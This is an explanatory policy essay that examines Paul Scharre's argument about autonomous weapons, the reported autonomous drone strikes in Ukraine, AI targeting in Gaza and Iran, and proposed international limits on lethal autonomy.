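# Paul Scharre's "The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare" and limits on autonomous weapons

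## What does Scharre's essay argue?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Militaries have used limited versions since the 1980s, mainly to shoot down incoming missiles. Since 2014 governments have discussed rules for such weapons at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where every participating state must agree to a decision. They still had no rules in February 2024, when Paul Scharre published *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* in Foreign Affairs. Scharre argued that the war in Ukraine was pushing armed forces towards autonomous weapons, that a treaty banning all of them was unlikely, and that states should agree on five narrower limits while they still could.

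Scharre led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the first US policy on autonomy in weapons. According to TIME, he left the Pentagon in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank on military affairs. CNAS's profile, *Paul Scharre*, lists him as executive vice president. His essay reflects this background by starting with the reasons a commander would want autonomous weapons.

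### Degrees of autonomy

Most drones today are piloted remotely by a person who steers over a radio link and chooses the target. Many Ukrainian drones now also have terminal guidance, software that steers the drone over the last stretch to a target the pilot has chosen. In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre writes that this stretch is several hundred metres and that the software takes over if jamming breaks the link.

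At least 30 countries operate defensive systems with an autonomous mode, either to shoot down aircraft and missiles or to protect ground vehicles from rockets. The US Army's Patriot is an example. Once the crew switches the mode on, the system detects incoming threats and fires at them, while people watch and can intervene. Specialists call this having a human "on the loop", whereas a human "in the loop" must approve each attack before it happens. A Patriot in this mode strictly meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre calls such systems partially autonomous, because people supervise them and use them only for defence.

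Scharre is concerned about weapons that search an area, find their own targets and attack them without human supervision. The essay opens with Saker, a Ukrainian company that claimed to have fielded such a weapon, though Scharre notes that nobody had independently verified this.

These arrangements are hard to separate in practice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both used to work at the Pentagon, argue that autonomy is a spectrum and that the useful question is how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets (*The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026). They do not classify targeting support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets for a person to decide on, as weapons. Scharre's argument draws on both autonomous weapons and targeting support systems, since either can speed up a war.

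### From jamming to machine speed

The essay starts with the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies in Ukraine use small drones heavily, to scout and to attack, and both have learned to stop them without hitting the drone, by jamming the link or by locating the pilot and attacking that position. Either method works because a remotely piloted drone is useless without its operator. A drone that needs no link defeats both methods, so the defender has to find and destroy the drone itself, which is harder. This is the most solid part of the essay because it assumes little about the technology. Software doesn't have to outthink anybody to finish a mission after the link drops.

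Scharre described a further incentive for autonomy in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, recorded in October 2025. Ten thousand drones at the front need about ten thousand pilots, who take time to train. With autonomy, one person might launch a hundred drones, and copying the software costs almost nothing.

Militaries want software that shortens the time between finding a target and striking it. Swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves, would react faster than people can. Scharre expects rivals to automate to keep pace with each other, leading to "an escalating spiral of greater automation and less human control", though commanders could in theory use the time saved to think. In the interview he borrows a question from Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors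 handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly.

Scharre restated this argument in March 2026, during a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the military's use of the company's models. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) describes massive swarms overwhelming human defenders, who respond by using more autonomy themselves. The people in charge can then no longer check everything the software does and have to trust it.

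The essay describes the end state as war "executed at machine speed and beyond human control". Scharre illustrates it with high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell shares faster than any person can follow. He also draws on Chen Hanghui, a scholar at the Army Command College of China's People's Liberation Army, who wrote of a "singularity" on the battlefield. In the passage, which Scharre quotes in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, combat gets faster until the human brain cannot cope with the changing situation and has to give up most decisions to intelligent machines. Scharre adds in the essay that beyond that point machines would plan and run whole campaigns, and people would only switch them on and watch. Chen writes as if this will happen, whereas Scharre treats it as a hypothesis. Outside China, the retired US general John Allen and the entrepreneur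 Amir Husain describe much the same thing under the name "hyperwar".

The trading comparison is the more useful of the two illustrations because markets have already been through a version of the failure Scharre fears. In a flash crash, algorithms react to one another and prices collapse before anyone can step in. Scharre fears that armies could stumble into a "flash war" in the same way. He points out that markets have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too violently, while war has no good way to call a timeout. An exchange can stop all its traders at once because they depend on it, but no comparable authority can stop two armies. Later in the interview he suggests "human circuit breakers", limits inside a military's own systems that would require a person to act before an operation continues. These could contain a malfunction, but they would do less about the competition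 between the two sides, since a side that pauses alone gives the other time to act.

In another respect, the comparison with stock trading exaggerates how fast a war would move. Trading is a rather poor model for a land war like Ukraine's, because missiles and infantry move much more slowly than electronic share orders. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that an exchange of missiles would still take hours and a ground invasion at least days. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where attacks have taken down Ukrainian digital infrastructure in seconds and where he expects people to cede control much sooner, so trading is a good model for cyberwar.

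### What the spiral needs

Jamming gives an army a reason to automate the end of a drone's flight, and perhaps the search for targets. Jamming alone does not set off a spiral of automation, because that happens only when deciding quickly matters more than deciding correctly.

Scharre told the Harvard International Review, in *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, that missile defence would fail in some conditions if a person first had to see the threat, decide and press a button. But he called such cases narrow, and all of them were defensive at the time of the interview. He also said that people provide a layer of safety against accidents and an understanding of what is going on.

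Scharre gave 80,000 Hours two examples of that understanding. A commander can tell soldiers to defend themselves but not to start a war, and they will interpret the order sensibly. In Afghanistan, Scharre had his sniper rifle ready behind a man who might have been herding goats or might have been radioing the position of Scharre's team. His unit had previously met a scout posing as a goatherd. Then the man began to sing, which seemed an odd thing for an enemy scout to do, and Scharre left him alone. The story shows that a decision to kill can depend on evidence that better weapon recognition would not supply, though one anecdote cannot settle what software will be able to do.

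For commanders to leave the machines switched on, the machines also have to work well enough against an enemy who is trying to break them. Scharre worries that AI systems fail badly in situations outside their training data, which war constantly produces. His best example is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. CNAS notes that people were in the loop both times, but that automation helped keep them from understanding what the system was doing. After the second loss, the US military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion. This failure led to less automation, the reverse of a spiral. The United States could do without the Patriot in a campaign that took Baghdad in three weeks, but a country fighting for its survival might keep using a faulty system.

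*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), offers a reason for restraint, which is that dependence on autonomy becomes a weakness enemies can target by poisoning data, feeding a system misleading inputs or attacking it electronically. But ARI also holds that "on the loop" supervision breaks down in real operations because people trust the machine too readily, have too little time, and end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If ARI is right, people could stay at their consoles and approve whatever came up, and the spiral could run without any government deciding to remove them from the loop.

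Rivals must also believe they are falling behind. Scharre observes that states can count tanks and aircraft but have no good way to compare swarming algorithms without fighting. He concludes that this may make miscalculation, and therefore war, more likely. The uncertainty probably contributes to the spiral too, since military planners who cannot measure a rival's software have reason to assume the worst.

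Finally, armed forces have to be able to change quickly, and Scharre's own evidence suggests they are bad at it. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States and China are "clearly not" in an arms race over AI, as academics use the term, and cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI took about 1% of the US defence budget. He put the US military at least five years behind the frontier in adopting AI, and said US Air Force drone pilots still wear flight suits in a cockpit on the ground. In the same interview he warned of a dangerous "arms race in speed". His two remarks about arms races can both be true, because pressure to act faster need not cause a surge in spending, but the first makes a race in speed look less imminent.

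This brake is hardly a safeguard, though, since nobody designed it as one and Scharre wants it gone. In March 2026 he blamed bureaucracy, slow procurement and military culture for holding back the Pentagon's use of AI, and urged it to adopt AI faster while keeping the technology under human control. His June essay in Foreign Affairs argues even more strongly for speed, on the basis that competitors will otherwise pull ahead. He warned about this same competitive reasoning in 2024, and now finds it persuasive for his own country. His critics could fairly call this inconsistent, but it is also decent evidence that the competitive pressure is real.

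### How soon?

The 2024 essay gives no date for machine-speed war. Its tone is urgent, and it describes the window for regulation as "closing fast", but in his 2023 book Scharre had written that warfare dominated by AI-driven swarms was "likely decades away, if at all", and that a battlefield singularity was unlikely even in the medium term.

Scharre gave 80,000 Hours a more specific timeline. He expected isolated uses of autonomous weapons over the next five to ten years. In 15 to 20 years, he thought, militaries might use small swarms for particular tasks and autonomous weapons more widely, and something like the singularity might arrive in 30 or 40 years. In *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare*, also from October 2025, he asked the interviewer, Rai Sur, to picture militaries that had absorbed much more AI "15 to 30 years down the road".

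These dates are guesses, and one reason to distrust them is that Scharre told Rodriguez that AI advances he would once have expected around 2040 were already happening. But he expects institutions to cause most of the delay, so faster progress in software would shorten it only partly. He does not revise the estimate when he writes in Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) that "the age of AI warfare is already here", because his examples from the US war on Iran are targeting support tools that synthesised intelligence, helped to prioritise targets and built strike packages.

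The essay's urgency is best read as concern about the weapons themselves. Governments can ban a weapon more easily before its use becomes widespread, and according to Scharre, autonomous weapons will be in widespread use long before any singularity.

### The harms and the five proposals

Scharre fears that if war outran human control, leaders would be unable to contain or end it. He also describes harms that could occur without such a singularity. He concedes that autonomous weapons could conceivably spare civilians by hitting combatants more precisely, but a government that cared little about civilians, or wanted to punish them, could send out masses of these weapons to kill thousands at a time. Soldiers would also lose protection, because a machine may fail to recognise a genuine surrender. He also fears accidents between rival drones in contested areas, and counts automation in nuclear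 forces among the most extreme risks.

Scharre proposes that states adopt a principle setting the minimum human involvement in decisions to kill, and that they ban antipersonnel autonomous weapons, which target people rather than vehicles or equipment. He also proposes that states share best practices for testing military AI, agree to keep nuclear weapons under strict human control, and write rules for how autonomous drones operate at sea and in the air.

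None of the essay's proposals limits the speed of warfare directly. Only the proposed minimum standard for human involvement would do much to slow the fighting, because someone would need enough information to judge an attack lawful before authorising it. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a speed limit on warfare seems appealing, but that he does not know how anyone would impose one in practice.

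## Are autonomous weapons arriving as he said?

Scharre's opening evidence in 2024 was a company's account of its own product. In October 2023, Saker told the Forbes contributor David Hambling that its quadcopter, the Saker Scout, was attacking Russian forces without human oversight. *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, Robophilosophy's summary of Hambling's article, says the Scout could carry three kilograms of bombs about 12 kilometres, recognise up to 64 types of Russian military object, and keep working where radio links were jammed. DroneXL (2023) adds that the autonomous mode had seen very little use.

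The Scout also had a more ordinary job, finding targets for pilots of first-person-view drones, who steer by video from the aircraft and would check each target before attacking it. Ukraine's defence ministry described a similar use when it approved the drone. Militarnyi's *Drones with artificial intelligence will perform combat missions of the Armed Forces* gives the ministry's account, in which the software spots enemy equipment, records its coordinates and sends them to a command post for a decision. In that role the Scout is a targeting support system, but the same aircraft could be an autonomous weapon on its next flight, and nobody could tell from the hardware which job it had done.

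Scharre called Saker's claim unverified, yet in the next paragraph of his Foreign Affairs essay he cited "the deployment of Saker's drone" as proof that time to regulate was running out. An unverified claim is not strong enough evidence for that. His safer claim was that the technology already existed and that turning it into an autonomous weapon would be a small technical step. That claim did not depend on Saker and has held up well.

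### The last few hundred metres

Terminal guidance is the kind of autonomy that the war in Ukraine has made common. Once a drone's pilot has marked a target on the video feed, the software tracks the target's image and can steer the drone into the target if the link to the pilot fails.

A drone can also lose its link to its pilot without enemy jamming. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists terrain, distance and the curvature of the Earth as other causes. For example, a hill can block the signal as a drone dives at a trench.

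A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon, but once its link is lost, nobody can call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or the software starts tracking the wrong object.

In late 2024 a senior Ukrainian official told Reuters that Ukraine was using dozens of domestically made AI systems to guide drones to their targets. The Christian Science Monitor, which carried the story as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, reported that early tests found such drones far more likely to hit their targets, but that only a small part of the fleet had the technology. By June 2026, Scharre (2026) wrote that "many" Ukrainian drones had it. He also described long-range Ukrainian drones that navigate up to 600 miles without GPS by comparing camera images with stored satellite images.

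Neither technique involves choosing a target. But a drone that can navigate to a place and steer itself into an object needs only the further ability to recognise the object without a pilot marking it. Scharre called this step small because object recognition is a mature commercial technology.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist reported a claim that someone had taken that step two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, said that his drones, with no person directing them, had killed Russian soldiers in a battlefield trial. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two soldiers died. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the trial near Chasiv Yar, a town just west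 of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, which would be a few months after Scharre's essay appeared.

People chose the area and the moment, then switched the drones into what Kokhanovskyy calls "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, and their software searched the area and chose targets. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes him as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed". If he described the instruction accurately, it made no allowance for wounded soldiers and did not tell the drones to check whether anyone was trying to surrender. Scharre's essay warned about a different problem, machines that fail to recognise surrender.

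The only source for all this is Kokhanovskyy, whose business is making drones. Kyiv has not confirmed the trial. The drones sent back no video, so the death count, which León Castellanos-Jankiewicz gives as "at least two" in Tech Policy Press, cannot have come from them. Gerald Mako, who wrote the second Small Wars Journal article, points out that this will be a general problem, because an attack without a data link may leave no operator logs or footage, which makes it hard to investigate and easy to deny.

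It is also unclear whether this was the first attack of its kind. Longreads mentions a United Nations report on a drone that may have attacked militia fighters on its own in Libya in 2020, though it is hard to prove that no person was involved.

Kokhanovskyy also says his company has not repeated the trial, perhaps because the results disappointed him or because Ukrainian policy prevented it. Either explanation would be some evidence against the idea that armies adopt these weapons as soon as they can build them.

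Ukraine's own policy is unclear. Mako writes that the country prohibits AI in the final stage of an attack, which is hard to reconcile with the terminal guidance on so many Ukrainian drones. Mako also writes that Ukraine officially fields no systems that select and engage targets without a person. In July 2026, however, Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, reports his remark and adds that no deaths from those attacks are publicly known. A government can test a weapon without fielding it, but the distinction is less clear when the tests take place in enemy-held territory during a war.

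### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence is better for a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. A Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been working autonomously. Its account relies on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators who had examined wreckage from Molniya drones that struck the city.

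Meduza gives their reasons. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside the wreckage. Its contents were unencrypted, and the experts found images of the terrain and code indicating which kinds of object the drone could recognise and attack.

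Of these findings, only the recognition code bears directly on whether software chose the target, and the experts who read it work for one side in the war. The missing antenna shows that nobody was steering the drone, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates wouldn't need one either. The terrain images show how the drone stayed on course. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Nvidia identified its module from photographs, which confirms what the hardware was but not what it was doing.

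Ukrainian officials showed reporters the remains of two other drones from the attack, but the published article contains no picture of the one that killed the three civilians. The claim that this drone was autonomous is therefore partly an inference from the others. The inference is reasonable, since the drones flew together and Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July.

According to the Ukrainian account, a Russian operator programmed the drone to fly to that particular petrol station. The software, which had been trained to recognise propane tanks, was supposed to pick the exact point to strike when the drone arrived. Before reaching the station, the drone failed to steer round a nearby building and blew up next to people who were sheltering.

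The three deaths came from a flying error and from a person's decision to send explosives to a petrol station in a city, so they do not show software mistaking people for a target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes the legal difficulty in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, writing that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Whether the rules governments are discussing would cover such an attack is a separate question.

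Under the usual definition the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, because it was built to make the final selection without a person. But it was limited to looking for one kind of object at one address, while Kokhanovskyy's drones could reportedly attack anything in an area. Horowitz and Kahn's advice in their Council on Foreign Relations article, to ask how autonomous a weapon is, helps distinguish the two attacks. The Molniya attack is the better documented, and its software had less to decide.

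Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) cites experts who described the deaths as probably the first Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. Both descriptions are only about Russia, so they are compatible with Kokhanovskyy's story.

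The strike does not look like a one-off. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026, sending them in waves. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same Nvidia module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings on the module date it to March 2025, long after Western governments restricted such exports to Russia. Nvidia told the Times that it does not sell the parts in Russia, but that resellers stock them widely and it cannot trace each one. This suggests that controlling components may do little to keep autonomous weapons scarce.

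### How common are they?

People still fly most drones. Scharre wrote in June 2026 that most drones were either remotely piloted or used simple automation, such as following set waypoints or returning to base after losing contact. Ukraine alone was making four million drones a year. CSIS estimates that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war and says that most uncrewed systems become useless when they lose the link to an operator. Meduza reports that until the Zaporizhzhia attacks, the only large-scale use of machine vision was to lock on to targets an operator had already picked.

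Compared with those numbers, the known attacks by autonomous weapons are few and experimental. The public record may well understate them, since the Bakhmut trial stayed out of the news for two years. But soldiers collect and study the wreckage of the drones that attack them, so they would almost certainly have noticed thousands of self-directed ones.

Scharre still describes the large swarms that worry him as a future development. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems quickly but produced only hundreds. The Zaporizhzhia strike came nine months after he told 80,000 Hours to expect isolated uses within five to ten years, which puts it at the early end of his range. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, the first isolated use had already happened when Scharre spoke.

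His explanation for the change holds up well. Ukraine introduced terminal guidance to get round jamming, and the Molniya had no radio link to jam. But autonomy is only one way to do without a radio link. Both armies also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The cable limits where the drone can go and can snag or snap, but it keeps a person in control until impact. Scharre does not consider this alternative in his essay, and it weakens his suggestion that a jammed army has to turn to autonomy.

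The attacks so far also provide little evidence about the larger part of his forecast, in which each side automates to keep up with the other's speed. A person can react fast enough to hit a soldier in a field or a propane tank. The designers removed the pilot because they could not rely on staying in contact with the drone, or perhaps because they wanted to launch more drones than they had pilots. Speed has mattered more in a different kind of military AI, where people still make the final decision.

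### Targets that a person approves

The best-known examples of targeting support systems come from Gaza, which Scharre's essay does not discuss. In November 2023, the Israeli news outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings for the Israeli military to bomb. In April 2024, about five weeks after the essay appeared, they published an account of Lavender, which marks individual people. According to Longreads, Lavender picks targets from patterns in their behaviour, with "little human oversight".

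The outlets' account of Lavender came from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was male. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. If that rate held across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

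The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts must examine each target independently to confirm an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because the officers were anonymous and the military has an obvious interest in its own version. Both sides agree that a person approved each attack, but they disagree about what the approval involved, which is what matters to a civilian in Gaza. At 20 seconds a target, one officer can review 180 an hour. Nobody working at that rate can weigh much evidence, yet the arrangement would still count as having a human in the loop.

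The United States used related tools on a large scale in its war with Iran. According to Foreign Affairs, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes in 39 days, from 28 February to 8 April 2026, or over 330 a day. Their software included the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It brings intelligence from many sources into a single display and now includes large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Scharre writes that the military used AI to prioritize targets and to assemble strike packages, the combinations of aircraft and weapons for a mission, while commanders frequently redirected planes to new targets mid-flight. He thinks this was probably the first significant use of large language models on a battlefield.

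American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and Mako says that in current practice a person makes the final decision to attack. The number of strikes does not measure how well people exercised that judgment. Air forces carried out intensive bombing campaigns long before AI, and more than 330 strikes a day spread over many planning staffs might leave time for proper checks. But the software appeals to militaries because it shortens the work before an approval, and unless they add reviewers as fast as they add targets, each reviewer has less time for each target.

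Scharre partly anticipated this, since he expected AI to speed up the search for targets. But he moves quickly to the spiral of automation and gives little attention to the stage in between, in which a person still approves attacks but does so too fast to judge them. According to the officers, Israel had reached that stage before his essay came out, without facing a rival that had automated first.

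This kind of AI may also spread faster than autonomous weapons. Jake Steckler of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says AI-enabled command systems and cheap semi-autonomous drones are reshaping the battlefields of Ukraine and the Middle East (Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). A military has to build drones by the thousand, whereas targeting software can run on commercial AI models. In June 2026 Scharre expected China's armed forces to have models as capable as the American ones within a few months, and every other military and armed group to be able to obtain such tools too.

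## Could rules short of a total ban keep humans in control?

In his Foreign Affairs essay, Scharre argues that governments will not ban all autonomous weapons, mainly because they are reluctant to give up a potentially valuable weapon to prevent harms that are still uncertain. Russia and the United States also oppose a ban, arguing that the law of war already deals with any problems. Scharre considers a treaty meaningless without the major military powers.

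Scharre's claim about the weapons' usefulness is weaker than his conclusion suggests. Midway through the essay, he writes that nobody knows their military value because nobody has fully developed them. By the end, he says their value is "simply too great" for a ban to work. These statements can both be true if a ban's prospects depend on the value governments expect, since a general who only hopes for an advantage will still advise against a treaty.

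One of Scharre's own examples complicates his point about major powers. He counts cluster munitions among the weapons that governments have banned with relative success. More than 100 states joined the 2008 treaty against them, but the United States, Russia and China never did. Ukraine also stayed out, and both it and Russia have used cluster munitions in the current war. A treaty without the big military powers can reduce the number of countries that use a weapon, but it does little to protect people in the wars those powers fight.

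### What do supporters of a treaty want?

Scharre ends his essay by rejecting a "simplistic and misleading choice" between banning all autonomous weapons and having no restrictions. The best-known supporters of a treaty were not offering that choice in 2024. The International Committee of the Red Cross had recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, prohibit those that target people, and restrict the rest. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in 2013 by demanding a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", but by 2024 it also wanted a mixture of prohibitions and restrictions. *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), by Human Rights Watch, one of the campaign's founders, still urges governments to support a draft treaty "banning and regulating" the weapons.

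So Scharre's contrast fits the campaign's name and early demands better than its position in 2024, and it hardly fits the Red Cross at all. It also leaves out how much he and these groups agree on. The Red Cross had already recommended a ban on antipersonnel autonomous weapons and limits on the area, duration and targets of an attack, all of which Scharre proposes. The bigger difference is that the Red Cross and the campaign want binding law, while Scharre would accept a political declaration for some of these rules.

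Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". In their October 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz and Kahn write that people who use the term may mean anything from a cruise missile that flies without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. They add that CCW negotiators have only recently agreed on how to characterise these weapons and still have no definition.

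In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz gave Jordan Schneider the example of a pilot who fires a radar-guided missile at what he believes is an enemy radar. Partway through its flight, the missile switches on a seeker, detects a radar and destroys it, and nobody can check whether that radar is on the roof of a hospital. Militaries have used such missiles since the 1980s. A total ban that defined autonomous weapons broadly could cover these missiles and the Patriot, which few people want to abolish. A very narrow definition might not prohibit anything that anyone plans to build, because a person always switches the weapon on.

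### What would a person have to know?

Scharre's human-control rule avoids part of this problem because it applies to the decision to attack, whatever the weapon. Before anyone authorises an attack, a human decision-maker must have "specific and sufficient information" about the intended target, the weapon, the environment and the context to determine whether the attack is lawful. Scharre adds that states could also agree to limit the geographic area, time and targets of any use of an autonomous weapon, to make human control meaningful in practice. States could adopt the rule as binding law, through the CCW or the UN General Assembly, or as a political declaration.

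Such rules would not require anyone to see the target or approve each shot. An officer could send a drone to look for tanks in a stretch of open country for half an hour, provided she knew enough about the place and the drone's software to judge what was likely to happen. The limits on area and time make that judgement possible, because she can find out who is in one valley this morning but not who will be in a whole province next week.

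By Ukraine's account, a Russian operator chose the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and so knew where it was and could expect civilians there. It isn't publicly known whether the station supplied Ukrainian forces, which would affect whether it was a lawful target. The Russians probably knew least about the weapon. Ukraine says they were still testing these drones, and this one failed to steer round a building. They couldn't weigh the danger to bystanders without some idea of how often the drones go astray, so under Scharre's rule they probably should not have launched it.

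The limits on area, time and targets would not have stopped them, though. The drone flew to one address, on one flight, to look for one kind of object, which is about as narrow a mission as an autonomous weapon can have. Scharre does not specify which targets would be acceptable. The Red Cross went further, suggesting that autonomous weapons be confined to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and to situations where no civilians are present. A petrol station in a city meets neither condition. Adding both conditions to Scharre's rule would protect civilians better, but it would also rule out attacks that many armies consider legitimate, and so might lose the rule some of the support he hopes for.

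A person approved each target in Gaza, so a rule confined to autonomous weapons would not apply, but Scharre's could because he framed it as a principle for lethal decisions in general. If the Israeli officers' account of Lavender is right, the approvals fell far short of that principle. An officer had about 20 seconds for each target and learned little more than that Lavender had flagged a man. He had no time to find out why, and being male is not evidence of being a fighter. Even if he knew the software's overall error rate, he could not tell whether this was one of the errors.

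If analysts examined each target independently, as the Israeli military says, the approvals may well have met the standard. Any government accused of breaking the rule could make the same claim. Outsiders would need records of what each officer saw and for how long to check that claim, and Scharre's proposal does not call for such records.

Washington and Moscow would object that existing law already covers this. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible steps to verify their targets, and refrain from attacks likely to cause excessive civilian harm. Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, told Schneider that humans must be responsible for the use of force whether the weapon is a bow and arrow or an autonomous system. Schneider asked what such rules were worth when a secretary of war tells commanders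 to kill everybody on a boat. Horowitz answered that this was a question about whether the Pentagon follows the law, not about AI.

The objection is strong for Zaporizhzhia. If the petrol station was a purely civilian site, attacking it with any weapon was illegal, and a government that ignores that law would probably ignore a new one. The objection is weaker for Gaza. The word "feasible" lets an army decide how much checking it has time for, and software that produces targets faster than people can examine them makes thorough checking look less feasible. Under a minimum standard, an army that could not check properly would have to attack less often. But "sufficient" is almost as vague as "feasible", and states would have to define it before the rule could restrain anyone.

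Another objection, which Scharre concedes in advance, is that his rule would legitimise autonomous weapons used in accordance with it. A government could launch something like the Zaporizhzhia drone, point to its narrow limits and claim international approval. But no treaty specifically prohibits autonomous weapons now, so the rule would mostly legitimise what states are already allowed to do. The objection would be stronger if a stricter treaty were achievable.

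### Weapons that target people

Scharre would ban antipersonnel autonomous weapons outright. Many combatants wear no uniform, and even people struggle to tell them from civilians. He thinks an algorithm would be much worse than a person at telling whether somebody holding a rifle is a combatant or a farmer protecting his land. He also thinks a machine is less likely than a person to recognise whether a soldier's surrender is real or faked.

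In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, makes a similar case from experience. In Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in. He authorised his men to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were injured. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. In close ground combat, he wants machines to inform the decision but never make it, because he believes that reading a person's intent takes judgement that more data will not provide.

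His story doesn't fit that conclusion well, because it describes human judgement failing, and he admits that software flagging contradictions between his sources might have changed the outcome. Horowitz disagrees with him. He doesn't find the ethical arguments against a weapon very persuasive if it is better at hitting a specific target than an 18-year-old soldier and a person is still accountable for using it.

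The need to protect soldiers who surrender is a better reason for the ban than doubts about accuracy. The law of war forbids attacking someone who has surrendered. A drone could identify enemy soldiers perfectly and still kill men who had put their hands up. If it had cut its communications, nobody could stop it.

Scharre's claim that the harm from these weapons "far exceeds their military value" is less convincing. He gives no evidence for it, and his own report that both armies in Ukraine use small drones to target personnel weakens it. Jamming affects those drones as much as it affects anti-tank drones. An army that depends on drones to hold off infantry would not consider the ban a small concession, and its government might resist it for the same reason Scharre expects governments to resist a total ban.

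The ban would cover the drones that Kokhanovskyy says killed soldiers near Bakhmut. It would not have applied in Zaporizhzhia, where three people died but the software reportedly looked for propane tanks. It would also not apply to a drone that attacks trucks, whoever is inside them. States could extend it to any autonomous weapon used in order to kill people, but investigators would then have to prove what the operator intended. Civilians would still need the human-control rule to protect them from weapons that look for objects.

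### The American rules

The United States has had a standard short of a ban since 2012, Directive 3000.09, which Scharre helped to draft. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023. The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Under an additional review described by the Congressional Research Service (2026), three senior officials must approve a covered weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for "urgent military need". According to Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), the directive also ensures that the weapons are limited to a geographical area and that people can terminate their operation, which comes close to part of what Scharre proposes.

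Horowitz pointed out to Schneider that the directive covers only how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons. Separate guidance, tied to the law of war, governs each use of force. The directive can therefore ensure that a weapon allows for human judgement, but it can't ensure that anyone exercises that judgement well. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict the reviews are. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through them.

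In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a new AI strategy. In the public text, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who signed it, mentions neither human judgement nor Directive 3000.09. The text therefore does not support Human Rights Watch's statement that the strategy "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgement, and the Congressional Research Service was still describing the directive as policy in March. The strategy also has a classified annex, which could change the requirement.

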